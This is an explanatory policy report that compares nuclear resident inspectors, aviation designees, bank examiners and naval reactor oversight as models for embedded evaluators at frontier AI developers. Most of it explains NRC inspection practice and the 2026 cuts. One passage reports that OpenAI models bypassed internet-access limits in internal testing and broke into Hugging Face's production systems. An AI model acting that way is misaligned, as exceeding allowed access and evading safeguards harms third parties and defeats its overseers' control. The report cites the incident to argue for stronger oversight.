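# Nuclear Resident Inspectors and Aviation Designees as Precedents for Embedded Oversight of AI Developers

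## Four ways to place an overseer inside a company

Embedded oversight is supervision by people who work inside a company for long periods, with nearly the same access as employees. The United States uses it in several industries where a failure can kill many people or spread through the economy. Public inspectors keep offices at every operating nuclear power plant. Employees of aircraft makers certify parts of their own company's designs on the government's behalf. Teams of examiners monitor the largest banks, and a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy oversees the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to try the idea in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI first let outside evaluators examine their internal systems.

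The older arrangements all place an overseer inside the organisation but have little else in common. They differ in who employs the overseer, how much the overseer can decide alone, and who finds out when the company objects. Anyone copying one of them for AI has to choose among those features.

### Why an overseer might need to be inside

A company that runs a reactor or trains an AI model knows far more about it than an official who reads its reports, and the case for embedding an overseer starts from this gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats the gap as a threat to a regulator's independence. Its *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) describes regulators who depend on companies for data and specialised knowledge and may be unable to view that material sceptically. More paperwork does not solve the problem, because thousands of pages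 may still cover only what the company chose to measure and write down.

An inspector on site can also gather information in person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US civilian reactors, says its resident inspectors read control-room logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and talk to workers about safety concerns. They can then compare the company's account of a repair with what they saw.

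An overseer who only visits may also find problems late. Federal rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, to examine each bank fully on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for certain small ones. A problem that starts a week after an examination could run for most of a year before the next one. The NRC launched its resident programme in 1978 to learn more about day-to-day plant conditions and respond to incidents faster. Its resident inspectors sometimes work at night and at weekends, and they give the agency its first assessment when something goes wrong.

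AI adds a difficulty because some of the risk appears during training and internal use, before the public has a product to test. Most outside evaluators have queried a model through an external interface shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests give a poor view of how a model interacts with the developer's own systems, at a time when developers increasingly use their most capable models for research and safety-critical work. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models bypassed limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check just before release comes too late for such an incident. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) adds that government supervisors with access to internal information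 could learn of new capabilities that a developer has not yet announced.

Overseers inside a company still rely heavily on information that the company gathers and sorts, because there are so few of them. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors for the whole country. The OCC has more than 2,500 examiners, but the banks and thrifts it supervises employed 1.3 million people at the end of 2017, or roughly 500 for each examiner. Being inside lets overseers check some of the company's information and ask for what is missing.

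### The arrangements side by side

A resident inspector is an NRC employee who works full time at one nuclear plant. Each operating plant has at least two, and the NRC confirmed in March 2026 that it would keep that number, even as it cut other inspection work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, authorises private people and organisations, called designees, to make certification findings on its behalf. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a manufacturer runs a unit whose staff, called unit members, act for the FAA. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the unit. The manufacturer may approve changes to its own designs, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*.

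A bank examiner is a public employee who reviews a bank's books, risks and management from inside, often as part of a team the regulator assigns to that bank. Several agencies employ examiners; the example here is the OCC.

Naval Reactors is the joint Navy and Department of Energy office that designs, runs and oversees US naval nuclear propulsion. It posts its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, so the organisation that checks the work is also responsible for the reactor.

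AI companies have added another arrangement, the embedded evaluator, who is employed by an independent organisation and works inside a developer by agreement with it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. The visits so far have lasted days or weeks, so "embedded" describes the evaluators' access more than the length of their stay.

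| Overseer | Who employs them | Who pays | Where they work | What they may decide | Who hears of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspector | The NRC | Nuclear companies, through fees to the NRC | An office at the plant | Which problems to raise; the NRC decides on enforcement | Plant operators and NRC managers; inspection reports are public |
| FAA designee (ODA unit member) | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes a supplier | The manufacturer or supplier | The company's own workplace | Whether a product meets FAA requirements, within the functions the FAA has delegated | For interference, an office in the company, which must report to the FAA |
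| Bank examiner (OCC) | The OCC | Banks, through fees to the OCC | The bank's offices, at large banks | What to propose as a finding; the OCC settles conclusions and enforcement | Reviewers and managers at the OCC, and the bank |
| Naval Reactors representative | Naval Reactors | Taxpayers, through the Navy and Energy budgets | Shipyards and laboratories | Whether work meets the office's standards; headquarters can order changes | The director of Naval Reactors |
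| Embedded evaluator | An independent organisation | No general rule; the parties settle it | The AI company's premises | What to report and recommend; the company decides what to change | Whoever the agreement names |

These designs differ less in their source of funding than one might expect. By law the NRC must recover about 100 percent of its budget, less certain exclusions, from applicants and licence holders (NRC, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). The OCC charges the banks it supervises. GAO lists fee funding among the factors that can threaten a regulator's independence, which is a fair worry for the agency as a whole. But a plant owner who dislikes an inspector's report cannot stop the inspector's salary, whereas the company whose product is under review pays the unit member's salary.

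Aviation also gives the most authority to the individual with the least independence. A unit member's finding can stand as the FAA's own, whereas a resident inspector, whose employer is independent of the plant, reports serious problems to NRC managers, who decide the penalty. Delegation lets the FAA use engineers it would otherwise have to hire. Congress has since tried to limit the drawbacks of this arrangement. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must approve each person a design company has selected for its unit since January 2022, and it may withdraw that approval at any time.

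The last column of the table may matter most for AI. If a manager at a maker of large aircraft harasses or threatens a unit member, the U.S. Code directs the member to report it to an office within the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA. This duty covers interference, not every technical dispute. At nuclear plants, the overseer already works for the regulator, and inspectors' assessments appear in public quarterly reports, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

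An embedded evaluator's contract has to provide all of this. Charnock and colleagues describe escalation options ranging from no formal procedure to reporting to a senior safety employee, the board or a government body. They recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, with the developer allowed to remove only sensitive information. Until a law requires such terms, they apply only if the developer agrees to them.

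### Regulatory capture

An overseer who works closely with a company risks regulatory capture, which means drifting towards serving the company's interests or sharing its outlook. GAO defines capture more narrowly, as a regulator acting for private interests at the public's expense because of something the interested parties did. The broader definition suits embedded oversight better, because an inspector can come to share the plant's outlook without anyone intending it.

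Material capture works through jobs and money. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank one day has a reason not to anger it, whether or not the public ever learns of a job offer. GAO notes that large, profitable banks can offer regulators' staff attractive careers. Wills expects the same problem in AI, where private employers pay far more than government. The usual defences are bans on owning shares in supervised companies, financial disclosure, and cooling-off periods before moving to industry. All have limits, because a regulator that closes off too many careers will struggle to recruit.

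Cultural capture works through a shared outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea in a study of financial regulation, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). According to a summary in ProMarket, a publication on economics and business, Kwak proposed that regulators are more inclined to accept a position if it comes from someone they see as a member of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. All three mechanisms can influence an honest official who has no interest in a better-paid job. They can also influence an AI evaluator who shares training, friends and assumptions with the researchers under review.

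When the resident programme was still new, Congress asked the NRC for a report on it, saying it feared that frequent contact with plant staff would make inspectors less objective. The NRC now limits an inspector to seven years at any one plant and discourages inspectors from attending social activities that involve plant employees. The OCC moves the lead examiners of large banks to a different bank every five years, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019).

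When inspectors rotate out, they take with them the detailed knowledge of the site that justified posting them there. Moving inspectors out of the building raises the same problem. To prevent capture, the OCC once planned to withdraw its staff from the offices of the large banks they supervise. Comptroller Joseph Otting dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

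A regulator can also make capture less useful to a company. GAO recommends layers of review by people with different incentives and relationships with the industry, and a written record of how the regulator reached each important decision. If several people must agree before a finding is dropped, a company gains little by winning over one of them. This protection is weaker where a single unit member's finding can settle a question. For a small team of AI evaluators, it would depend on whether anyone outside the company saw their evidence.

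### What different kinds of evidence can show

NRC regulations, in the text that FindLaw publishes, entitle a resident inspector to "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and forbid staff to announce the inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. The drafters evidently expected that someone might warn others. The rules show what the government intended, but they cannot establish whether inspectors use their access well or whether news of their arrival spreads anyway.

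Accident reports are the best source on how an oversight design fails. Investigators can reconstruct, in more detail than any routine review attempts, who knew about a defect, whom they told and why nobody stopped the work. But an inspector who notices a leaking valve and gets it repaired produces no accident report, so these reports don't show how often the same design succeeded.

Audits and staff surveys give a closer view of ordinary working days. GAO's auditors found that OCC examination teams were not required to document their internal deliberations or their communications with banks when making consequential decisions, which the statute would not reveal. The auditors interviewed 69 employees and reviewed documents from three bank examinations, and they warn that neither sample supports conclusions about the whole agency. A survey can reach more people, but it records only what they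 are willing to report about their managers.

Case studies by outsiders can explain how an organisation keeps up good habits over decades, which matters for a body as closed as Naval Reactors, but the organisation usually controls what the outsiders see. The 2026 trials at AI companies show that a developer can give outsiders this kind of access and that the outsiders can find something useful, but the trials are too few and too short to show that the access makes AI companies safer.

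Statistics and experiments can test whether oversight reduces harm, but their results need careful interpretation. Regulators tend to send more inspectors to worse performers, so a simple comparison can make inspection look harmful. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to count, so researchers turn to substitutes such as the number of problems that inspectors record. Those counts depend on inspection and reporting rules as well as on safety. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that it estimated would cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent. It also revised how it evaluates findings, the deficiencies that inspectors document, so that fewer will be recorded as having very low safety significance. A drop in recorded findings after that date would not, without other evidence, show that plants had become safer.

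Capture is harder still to measure. An inspector may be lenient out of sympathy for the company or because they soundly judged the problem to be small, and the file can look the same in both cases. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak wrote "I completely concede the identification problem", meaning that regulatory decisions have too many causes to isolate the effect of capture easily. Experiments that randomly assign inspectors or their working conditions can separate some of those causes. Reactor inspectors are unlikely to be assigned at random, so such evidence has to come mostly from settings where mistakes do less harm, and how far it applies to frontier AI developers remains open to argument.

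## What the rules have nuclear resident inspectors do

### From a two-person trial to every plant

In the early 1970s, inspectors visited American reactors from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time at the plants and most of the rest preparing for visits and writing them up, so they relied on the owners' records for much of their information. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work soon passed to the NRC, began a trial in which it moved two inspectors close to reactor sites and gave each two sites to cover, according to NRC's *Celebrating 50 Years of the Resident Inspector Program*.

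After the trial, the NRC had to decide how much time on site was worth paying for. The head of its inspection office, Ernst Volgenau, in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), compared five arrangements and projected the figures for fiscal year 1981:

| Arrangement | Inspection office staff | Cost | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors travel from regional offices | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 |
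| Inspectors live near clusters of plants | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at each site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 |
| The same, with round-the-clock presence at operating plants | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at each site, plus constant presence in the control room | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 |

Volgenau recommended full-time inspectors working ordinary hours. Compared with the regional system, this would more than double the time on site and increase direct observation eightfold, for about 30 percent more money. Round-the-clock presence would have taken another 263 people, mostly to cover shifts when little significant happened, and Volgenau doubted that highly qualified inspectors would find such work challenging. That reasoning applies poorly to an AI company, where training runs continue all night. The paper also rated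 the recommended option as the one most likely to cause inspectors to lose their objectivity. The NRC knew about the danger of capture before it adopted the programme, and accepted that risk so that inspectors could see the work directly.

The NRC sent out 20 residents in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the agency came under heavy pressure to fill the remaining posts. According to the NRC, only 40 of a planned 49 residents were on site that September, partly because the accident had drawn inspectors away. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) warned against sending people out before they were ready. Residents received seven days of training on a reactor simulator, while plant operators normally received two to three months. Because regional offices had quotas to meet, some residents had gone to the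 plants they volunteered for, and some plants with poor records had no resident.

By December 1980 the NRC had filled 94 percent of the posts. *Task I.B.2*, an NRC record of its response to the accident, describes this as about the highest level the agency could expect to maintain, because people left and replacing them took time. Every operating site had a resident by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

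The 1979 plan was to have one resident for each reactor in operation or testing, plus another to lead the work at the site. Current policy, in NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A two-reactor site therefore has one fewer resident than under the 1979 plan.

### An office and an employee's access

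The NRC's *Inspections* rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a plant owner to provide rent-free office space for the agency's exclusive use, with heat, electricity and cleaning. It suggests 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. The office must be convenient to the plant, and nobody outside should be able to see or hear what happens inside. Privacy matters because workers bring safety complaints to residents. In the programme's early years, the NRC had residents collect their mail from a post office, sometimes 25 or 30 miles away, because it worried that a utility might tamper with confidential letters. GAO found that some residents lost six to eight hours a week this way.

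An inspector gets the same access as an employee only after showing identification and complying with the controls on security, radiation and personal safety. The NRC reworded its 1979 rule to stress this equivalence after comments on the draft. The wording also limits inspectors, since a resident cannot skip a radiation check that a mechanic must pass. It assumes that employees have broadly similar access. At an AI company, only some staff can reach a model's weights, so a copy of the rule would have to specify which employees' access an inspector would get.

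Neither plant staff nor contractors may announce an inspector's arrival. GAO reported that visiting inspectors in 1979 could take 30 minutes to get through the gate, which was long enough for someone to forewarn managers. Managers could usually predict the date of an inspection anyway. A resident is already inside and can walk into the control room without an escort.

### A weekday at the plant

Residents mostly work the day shift, when plants do most of their maintenance and testing. A day might begin in the control room, where the inspector reads the operators' log and compares the instrument readings with the limits in the plant's licence. An inspector who arrives early enough can hear the night crew hand over to the day crew and learn which equipment is out of service.

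Inspectors next walk through the plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told them to check for themselves that the valves and switches in safety systems were in the positions needed in an emergency. It also told them to look inside electrical panels for unauthorised jumpers (wires that bypass part of a circuit) and to compare what they found with the plant's records.

An inspector may stop to watch a crew repair a pump. The same instructions mention problems that a signed work order would not show, such as the wrong lubricant, badly tightened packing around a valve, and parts that aren't qualified for the job. The inspector can return later to see whether the crew tested the pump properly before putting it back into service.

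Inspectors spend part of the day on corrective-action records, in which the plant lists its problems and what it did about them. They check that the plant has identified each problem correctly and fixed it suitably. They refer minor problems back to the company. Inspectors may include these in a twice-yearly review of trends, but NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells managers to make sure that inspectors do not otherwise track or chart them. This leaves inspectors more time for larger risks, but it is then mostly up to the company to notice when small faults form a pattern. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, signs of corrosion accumulated for years before anyone understood what they meant.

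Even a diligent resident sees little of what happens at a site. The NRC acknowledges that its inspections cover only small samples, which inspectors choose by risk instead of at random. A resident or qualified substitute should be at the site every weekday, and any gap should last no more than three working days. For nights, weekends and holidays, the minimum is 50 hours a year per site for residents and visiting inspectors combined, which is less than 1 percent of the more than 5,600 such hours in a year. The NRC asks inspectors to vary these times so that plant staff cannot predict them.

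### What residents decide and what they pass upward

Residents know one plant well, and the regional offices send specialists who know a subject such as engineering or radiation protection well and can compare plants. In 1979 the NRC had written new procedures for residents but had not adjusted those for regional inspectors, and the two groups sometimes inspected the same pipes. Visiting inspectors now contact the senior resident before they come, learn what is happening at the plant, and share their results with the resident before they meet the plant's managers. Residents will take on more of the work, helping with engineering inspections as the NRC cuts back regional visits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes.

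The NRC never intended residents to operate a reactor, but it was less clear at first what they should say to the operators. GAO asked NRC officials whether a resident who saw a safety valve open during an accident, when it should have been closed, should stay silent, warn the operators or order them to act. It found no agreed answer. Residents now tell the operators promptly about any problem that matters for safety, and tell NRC managers too. They can also follow up a suspicion that no written procedure covers.

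Formal conclusions take longer because they go through NRC managers. A regional manager talks to the residents several times a week and discusses their findings before the residents present them to the company. Managers then oversee the grading of each finding and any penalty. Significant issues go up to a division director, the regional administrator and headquarters. Residents can be overruled within the NRC even when they are right. The NRC wants inspectors to give the plant the agency's position rather than their own interpretation, partly to avoid sending the company mixed messages.

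### Protections against capture, and their price

The seven-year limit on a resident's stay at one site dates from 1998. The NRC raised it to ten years, effective July 1, 2026, so the figure in its older public material no longer applies. Time at a site counts towards the limit even if the resident is promoted there. The limit applies to each site, so an inspector can spend a whole career as a resident by moving from plant to plant.

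Inspectors can also return. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, investigated a complaint about a resident who had left one plant and later become resident at a neighbouring plant operated by the same company. In between, the inspector had worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving that company. The office found that the posting complied with policy but that the policy was inconsistent, because a 2024 revision allowed repeat tours at one site while the chapter on objectivity still had its seven-year limit. Under the 2026 text, a resident can return after at least four years of other assignments, which may involve the same company, and the regional administrator should record the reasons.

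Other safeguards apply every year. Each resident must spend at least a week inspecting at another site, which gives them something to compare their own plant with. Managers should watch each inspector at work at least once a year. They must also use the annual appraisal to assess the inspector's objectivity, which the NRC defines as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a company. Senior managers also ask plant executives for their views of the NRC's work. This can expose a hostile or careless inspector, but executives have little reason to complain about one who is too friendly.

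The NRC publishes a yearly list of nuclear companies whose securities its staff generally may not own. Within about a year, 11 employees reported holding some. In the cases it had completed, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the employees had broken the rule, but found no evidence that they had worked substantially on matters involving those companies. The employees had to sell the securities. Federal criminal law also bars officials from taking part in a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Residents must disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and they generally may not recommend contractors to a plant.

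All of these rules apply to the individual inspector, but a company may gain more by persuading the inspector's superiors, which rotating residents does not prevent. In August 2019, NRC managers met privately with outside parties about tests of a type of electrical fire hazard. The outside parties asked the agency to halt the tests, and an NRC manager did so the same day. The agency later ran them under essentially the same procedures, duplicating about $377,000 in costs. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the undocumented contacts had influenced the decision to halt the tests.

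Rotation is also hard on the people it moves. In the programme's first years, residents had to watch which clubs their families joined and whom their children befriended under the NRC's code of conduct, even in towns where plant employees might be the only people with similar interests. GAO thought such strictness necessary, but expected it to make residents harder to recruit and keep. The NRC now offers them a special salary scale and incentives for relocating and for staying. A region may also post a successor up to 12 months before the incumbent leaves, paying two people for a time to avoid a gap. If all of the roughly 150 residents stayed for the full term, a seven-year limit would force about 21 moves a year and a ten-year limit about 15. The longer limit should mean fewer vacancies and more experienced inspectors, but it also gives each inspector three more years to grow close to the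 plant.

### The NRC since 2025

Congress made the NRC an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review. In May, he signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to overhaul its structure, culture and regulations so that companies can build more reactors, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). The order also told the agency to revise its oversight of existing plants to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In June, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

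The administration argues that the rules have held back new reactors and that existing plants have earned lighter supervision. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an agency statement that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites clear evidence that plants have performed better since 2000, and describes some inspections as taking many hours and finding very little.

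A good safety record justifies fewer inspections only if the inspections did little to produce it. Morgan Lewis credits the record to the operators, an industry safety body and the NRC's oversight, among others. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and called some of it significant for safety. One employee's account does not show how much inspectors would miss with fewer hours, but it is some evidence that inspection is more than a formality.

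The access rule was still in force in February 2026, and existing plants still have resident inspectors. However, the commissioners have told NRC staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as resources move away from oversight. Future changes to the oversight process will usually not need a vote by the commissioners, who will learn of them through documents that the NRC does not always publish. Next-generation reactors may not have resident inspectors.

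The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. The count covers the whole agency and begins before the executive orders, so it does not show how many residents left or how many people left because of the orders. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC powers to hire faster and pay more, but by July 2026 the agency had used them only to pay $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Officials blamed a reorganisation and an unfinished study of staffing needs.

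In December 2025 the NRC Office of the Inspector General listed reforming regulation "while ensuring regulatory integrity" first among the agency's challenges. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote in a September 2026 letter that they supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied the combined effect of changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents at once (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make time for the rewriting, what formal objections its staff had filed, and what decline in safety would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed.

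## How the nuclear regulator grades a finding and responds

The NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000 to decide how closely to watch each plant. It replaced performance reviews that had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and hard for outsiders to follow, according to King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper from the NRC's top staff official to its commissioners. NRC staff now give each finding a colour, and the colours largely determine what the agency does next.

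### What the NRC measures

The NRC divides a plant's performance into three areas, with seven "cornerstones" in total. Reactor safety has four: avoiding events that could start an accident, having safety systems that respond if one starts, keeping intact the barriers that contain radioactive material, and being ready for an emergency. Radiation safety has two, one for workers and one for the public. Safeguards has one, which is protection against sabotage and intruders.

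Some of the information comes from the companies. Each quarter they report nearly 20 performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2011), which sat on the panel that evaluated the system's pilot. The rest comes from the standard "baseline" inspections that every plant receives, which include the residents' daily rounds. At the start of 2026 these inspections took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. The regulator's staff designed the grades for inspection findings to match the indicator thresholds so that both could use one colour scale (NRC, 2021).

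The indicators have become less useful as plants have improved. Between 2015 and 2024, the average number of indicators outside the green band each year was 86 percent lower than in the previous 15 years, and every one that was outside it involved a type of plant disruption that inspectors already follow up individually. The NRC's staff set out in 2025 to design better indicators but gave up after companies told them that the agency already had access to enough plant data. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell called this a missed opportunity in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. The staff also abolished the separate procedure for checking the figures that companies report, and moved its main elements into other inspections.

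### From a problem to a colour

An inspector who finds a problem has to establish whether the company fell short of a requirement or standard. If it did not, as when a pump fails through nobody's fault, the NRC assigns no colour, however serious the failure, although it can deal with the risk in other ways. If the company did fall short, the inspector decides whether the problem is minor or serious enough to count as a finding.

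Screening questions then sort the findings, and the great majority get the lowest grade, Green. The others need a closer look. For most reactor equipment, NRC analysts estimate how much the fault raised the plant's core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability of severe fuel damage. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026). The last column applies them to an invented plant with a broken emergency generator.

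| Colour | Safety significance | Added core damage frequency per year | Time the generator is out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Up to about 2 days |
| White | Low | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | About 2 to 18 days |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | About 18 to 182 days |
| Red | High | Above 10⁻⁴ | More than about 182 days |

Suppose the plant's core damage frequency is normally 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ while the generator is out of service because of a maintenance error. Analysts multiply the difference, 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, by the fraction of the year that the generator was unavailable. Thirty days adds 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 30/365, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. Fifteen days adds about 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is White, and one day about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is Green. The same fault can be trivial or serious depending on how long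 it lasts, including repair time, so a company has a reason to look for faults early.

The NRC applies a second scale, with thresholds ten times lower, to the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material. Risk in much of emergency planning, security and radiation protection is hard to calculate this way, so the NRC grades findings in those areas mainly against fixed criteria.

A panel of NRC managers reviews any finding that looks worse than Green and sets a preliminary colour. The company can then respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel makes its final decision. The company can also appeal that decision, but the finding keeps its colour during the appeal. The NRC aims to finish the process within 255 days of identifying the problem, not counting any appeal.

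### What each colour triggers

The Action Matrix is a table that links the colours of a plant's findings and indicators to the NRC's response. This is the version in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), slightly simplified:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything Green, or White findings that the company identified itself | Baseline inspections only; the company fixes its own problems |
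| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other Whites | The company analyses the causes; NRC inspectors check the analysis |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | A deeper inspection, which also assesses how far the problem extends and whether safety culture contributed; a public meeting with a senior regional official |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | A broad inspection of the plant and its safety culture; a written list of commitments; a meeting with the commissioners; possibly an order to shut down |
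| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the company can protect the public | An order to shut down |

A plant stays in its column until inspectors are satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem, even if an indicator has returned to green. Before a plant can leave Column 4, the company must also carry out the commitments it made to the NRC. Regional staff may then continue some extra oversight for up to two years. Plants already shut down with serious problems can go into a separate process, in which the NRC decides when they may restart.

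Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant run by Entergy, moved up through most of these levels of oversight and then back down. On March 31, 2013, while Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling, contractors were removing its stator, the roughly 500-ton stationary part of the main generator. The temporary lifting equipment collapsed, killing one worker and injuring eight. The falling stator cut off Unit 1's outside power and broke a water pipe used for firefighting. Unit 2, which had been running at full power, shut down automatically and later lost part of its outside power when water reached electrical equipment.

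In March 2014 the NRC proposed a Red finding for Unit 1 and a Yellow for Unit 2. After hearing Entergy's case, it decided in June on Yellow for both. The NRC also found gaps in the barriers meant to keep floodwater out of rooms with safety equipment, and issued another Yellow for each unit in January 2015. With two Yellows each, both reactors moved to Column 4 that March. A large team inspected the plant in early 2016, Entergy agreed to a list of improvements that June, and the NRC returned the plant to Column 1 in June 2018.

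Two Yellows would have the same effect under today's rules. The case shows that the matrix can keep pressure on a company for years, well after the damage is repaired. But the NRC took nearly 15 months to settle the colour rating for a fatal accident, and the plant reached Column 4 almost two years after the accident.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

A company can predict how the NRC will respond to a Yellow finding, and people who live near a plant can look up its column in the matrix on the agency's website. The NRC withholds some security information but publishes its yearly assessment of each plant. If NRC managers want to respond more or less severely than the matrix provides, the agency's executive director must approve the exception, and the NRC publishes the reasons. This makes it harder for the agency to favour a company secretly, at least after a finding has been assigned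 a colour.

The earlier decision about whether a problem is minor has been less consistent. NRC regions recorded very different numbers of Green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013. New guidance and training narrowed the gap, but the staff still thought the screening questions left too much to individual interpretation.

Slow grading does not have to delay repairs, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down at any time without waiting for the matrix. But slow grading can delay the search for similar weaknesses elsewhere in the plant, because much of that follow-up inspection happens only after the agency has decided the finding's colour.

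Precise thresholds also encourage disputes about the numbers behind them. In the generator example, suppose the owner persuaded the NRC that portable equipment would have halved the added risk. Thirty days out of service would then add about 8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the finding would drop from Yellow to White. The time out of service can also be uncertain. If the generator passed one monthly test and failed the next, it might have broken on any day in between, and the finding could be Green, White or Yellow depending on the day. Both sides at least accept added risk as the measure, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

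Safety culture has no such number even in the nuclear industry. The term means the shared attitudes and habits that lead people at a plant to put safety first. NRC staff look for signs of it by tagging findings that they trace to human performance or to poor handling of known problems. Under the May 2026 rules, a site has a "theme" if it gets 20 human performance findings in 12 months, or 12 for poor handling of known problems. If the theme persists through three assessments in a row, which takes about another year, the NRC usually opens a formal issue. The standard is stricter for workers' freedom to raise concerns, where a single finding can be enough if it affects more than one person.

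Even a formal issue does not move a plant to a different column. The NRC can ask the company to assess its culture, but the matrix requires a close look only after a Yellow or Red finding or indicator, which may be too late. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) points out that safety culture often erodes before significant events. Davis-Besse had good ratings until its corroded reactor head was discovered in 2002.

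### What changed in 2026

The commissioners revised the system twice in early 2026. The first changes, which the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) dates to January 27, were to the matrix. Several White findings or indicators could previously put a plant in Column 3. They no longer can, so a plant with five Whites can now be in Column 2, as can a plant with one. White findings that a company identifies itself no longer count towards its column. In the generator example, a company that discovered its own 15-day failure would stay in Column 1, though inspectors would still review its analysis of the cause. Morgan Lewis describes this as an incentive for companies to look for such problems.

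The March decision cut inspections and raised the bar for recording a finding. King's paper had proposed these changes in yearly hours at each site:

| Type of inspection | Before | Proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety, including engineering | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
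| Indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

Part of the reduction had already begun in July 2025, when inspectors switched from examining an average number of items under each procedure to examining the minimum.

The commissioners adopted the proposal with changes. The staff wanted to end the routine team inspection of how each plant finds and fixes its own problems. According to Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memo that records the decision, the commissioners kept the inspection but made it smaller and less frequent. Two inspectors will now visit every three years, instead of four every two years. The commissioners also set a new 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years, rather than every year as the staff had planned.

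Obadina and Siwy calculate in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the first decision adds 35 hours a year to the staff's proposal and the second removes about 117. If nothing else changed, the total would be about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 percent, although the NRC announced a 38 percent reduction. Engineering inspections alone fall from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58.

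For most types of finding, the new screening test is whether a problem had some actual impact. A mistake that caused an unplanned shutdown counts as more than minor, but one that could only have made a future shutdown more likely is minor. A safety system that could not do its job also counts as more than minor, unlike one that lost some of its safety margin but still worked. A generator that was out of service for a day would therefore still produce a Green finding, whereas one that was wearing out but still able to run would not. The company must correct the problem in either case.

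Inspectors can also drop some questions before applying this test. If it is unclear whether a requirement applies, and the issue would be of very low significance anyway, they may decide it is not worth the effort to settle. The NRC widened this option in 2025 to cover more kinds of requirement, according to Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

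### The arguments over the cuts

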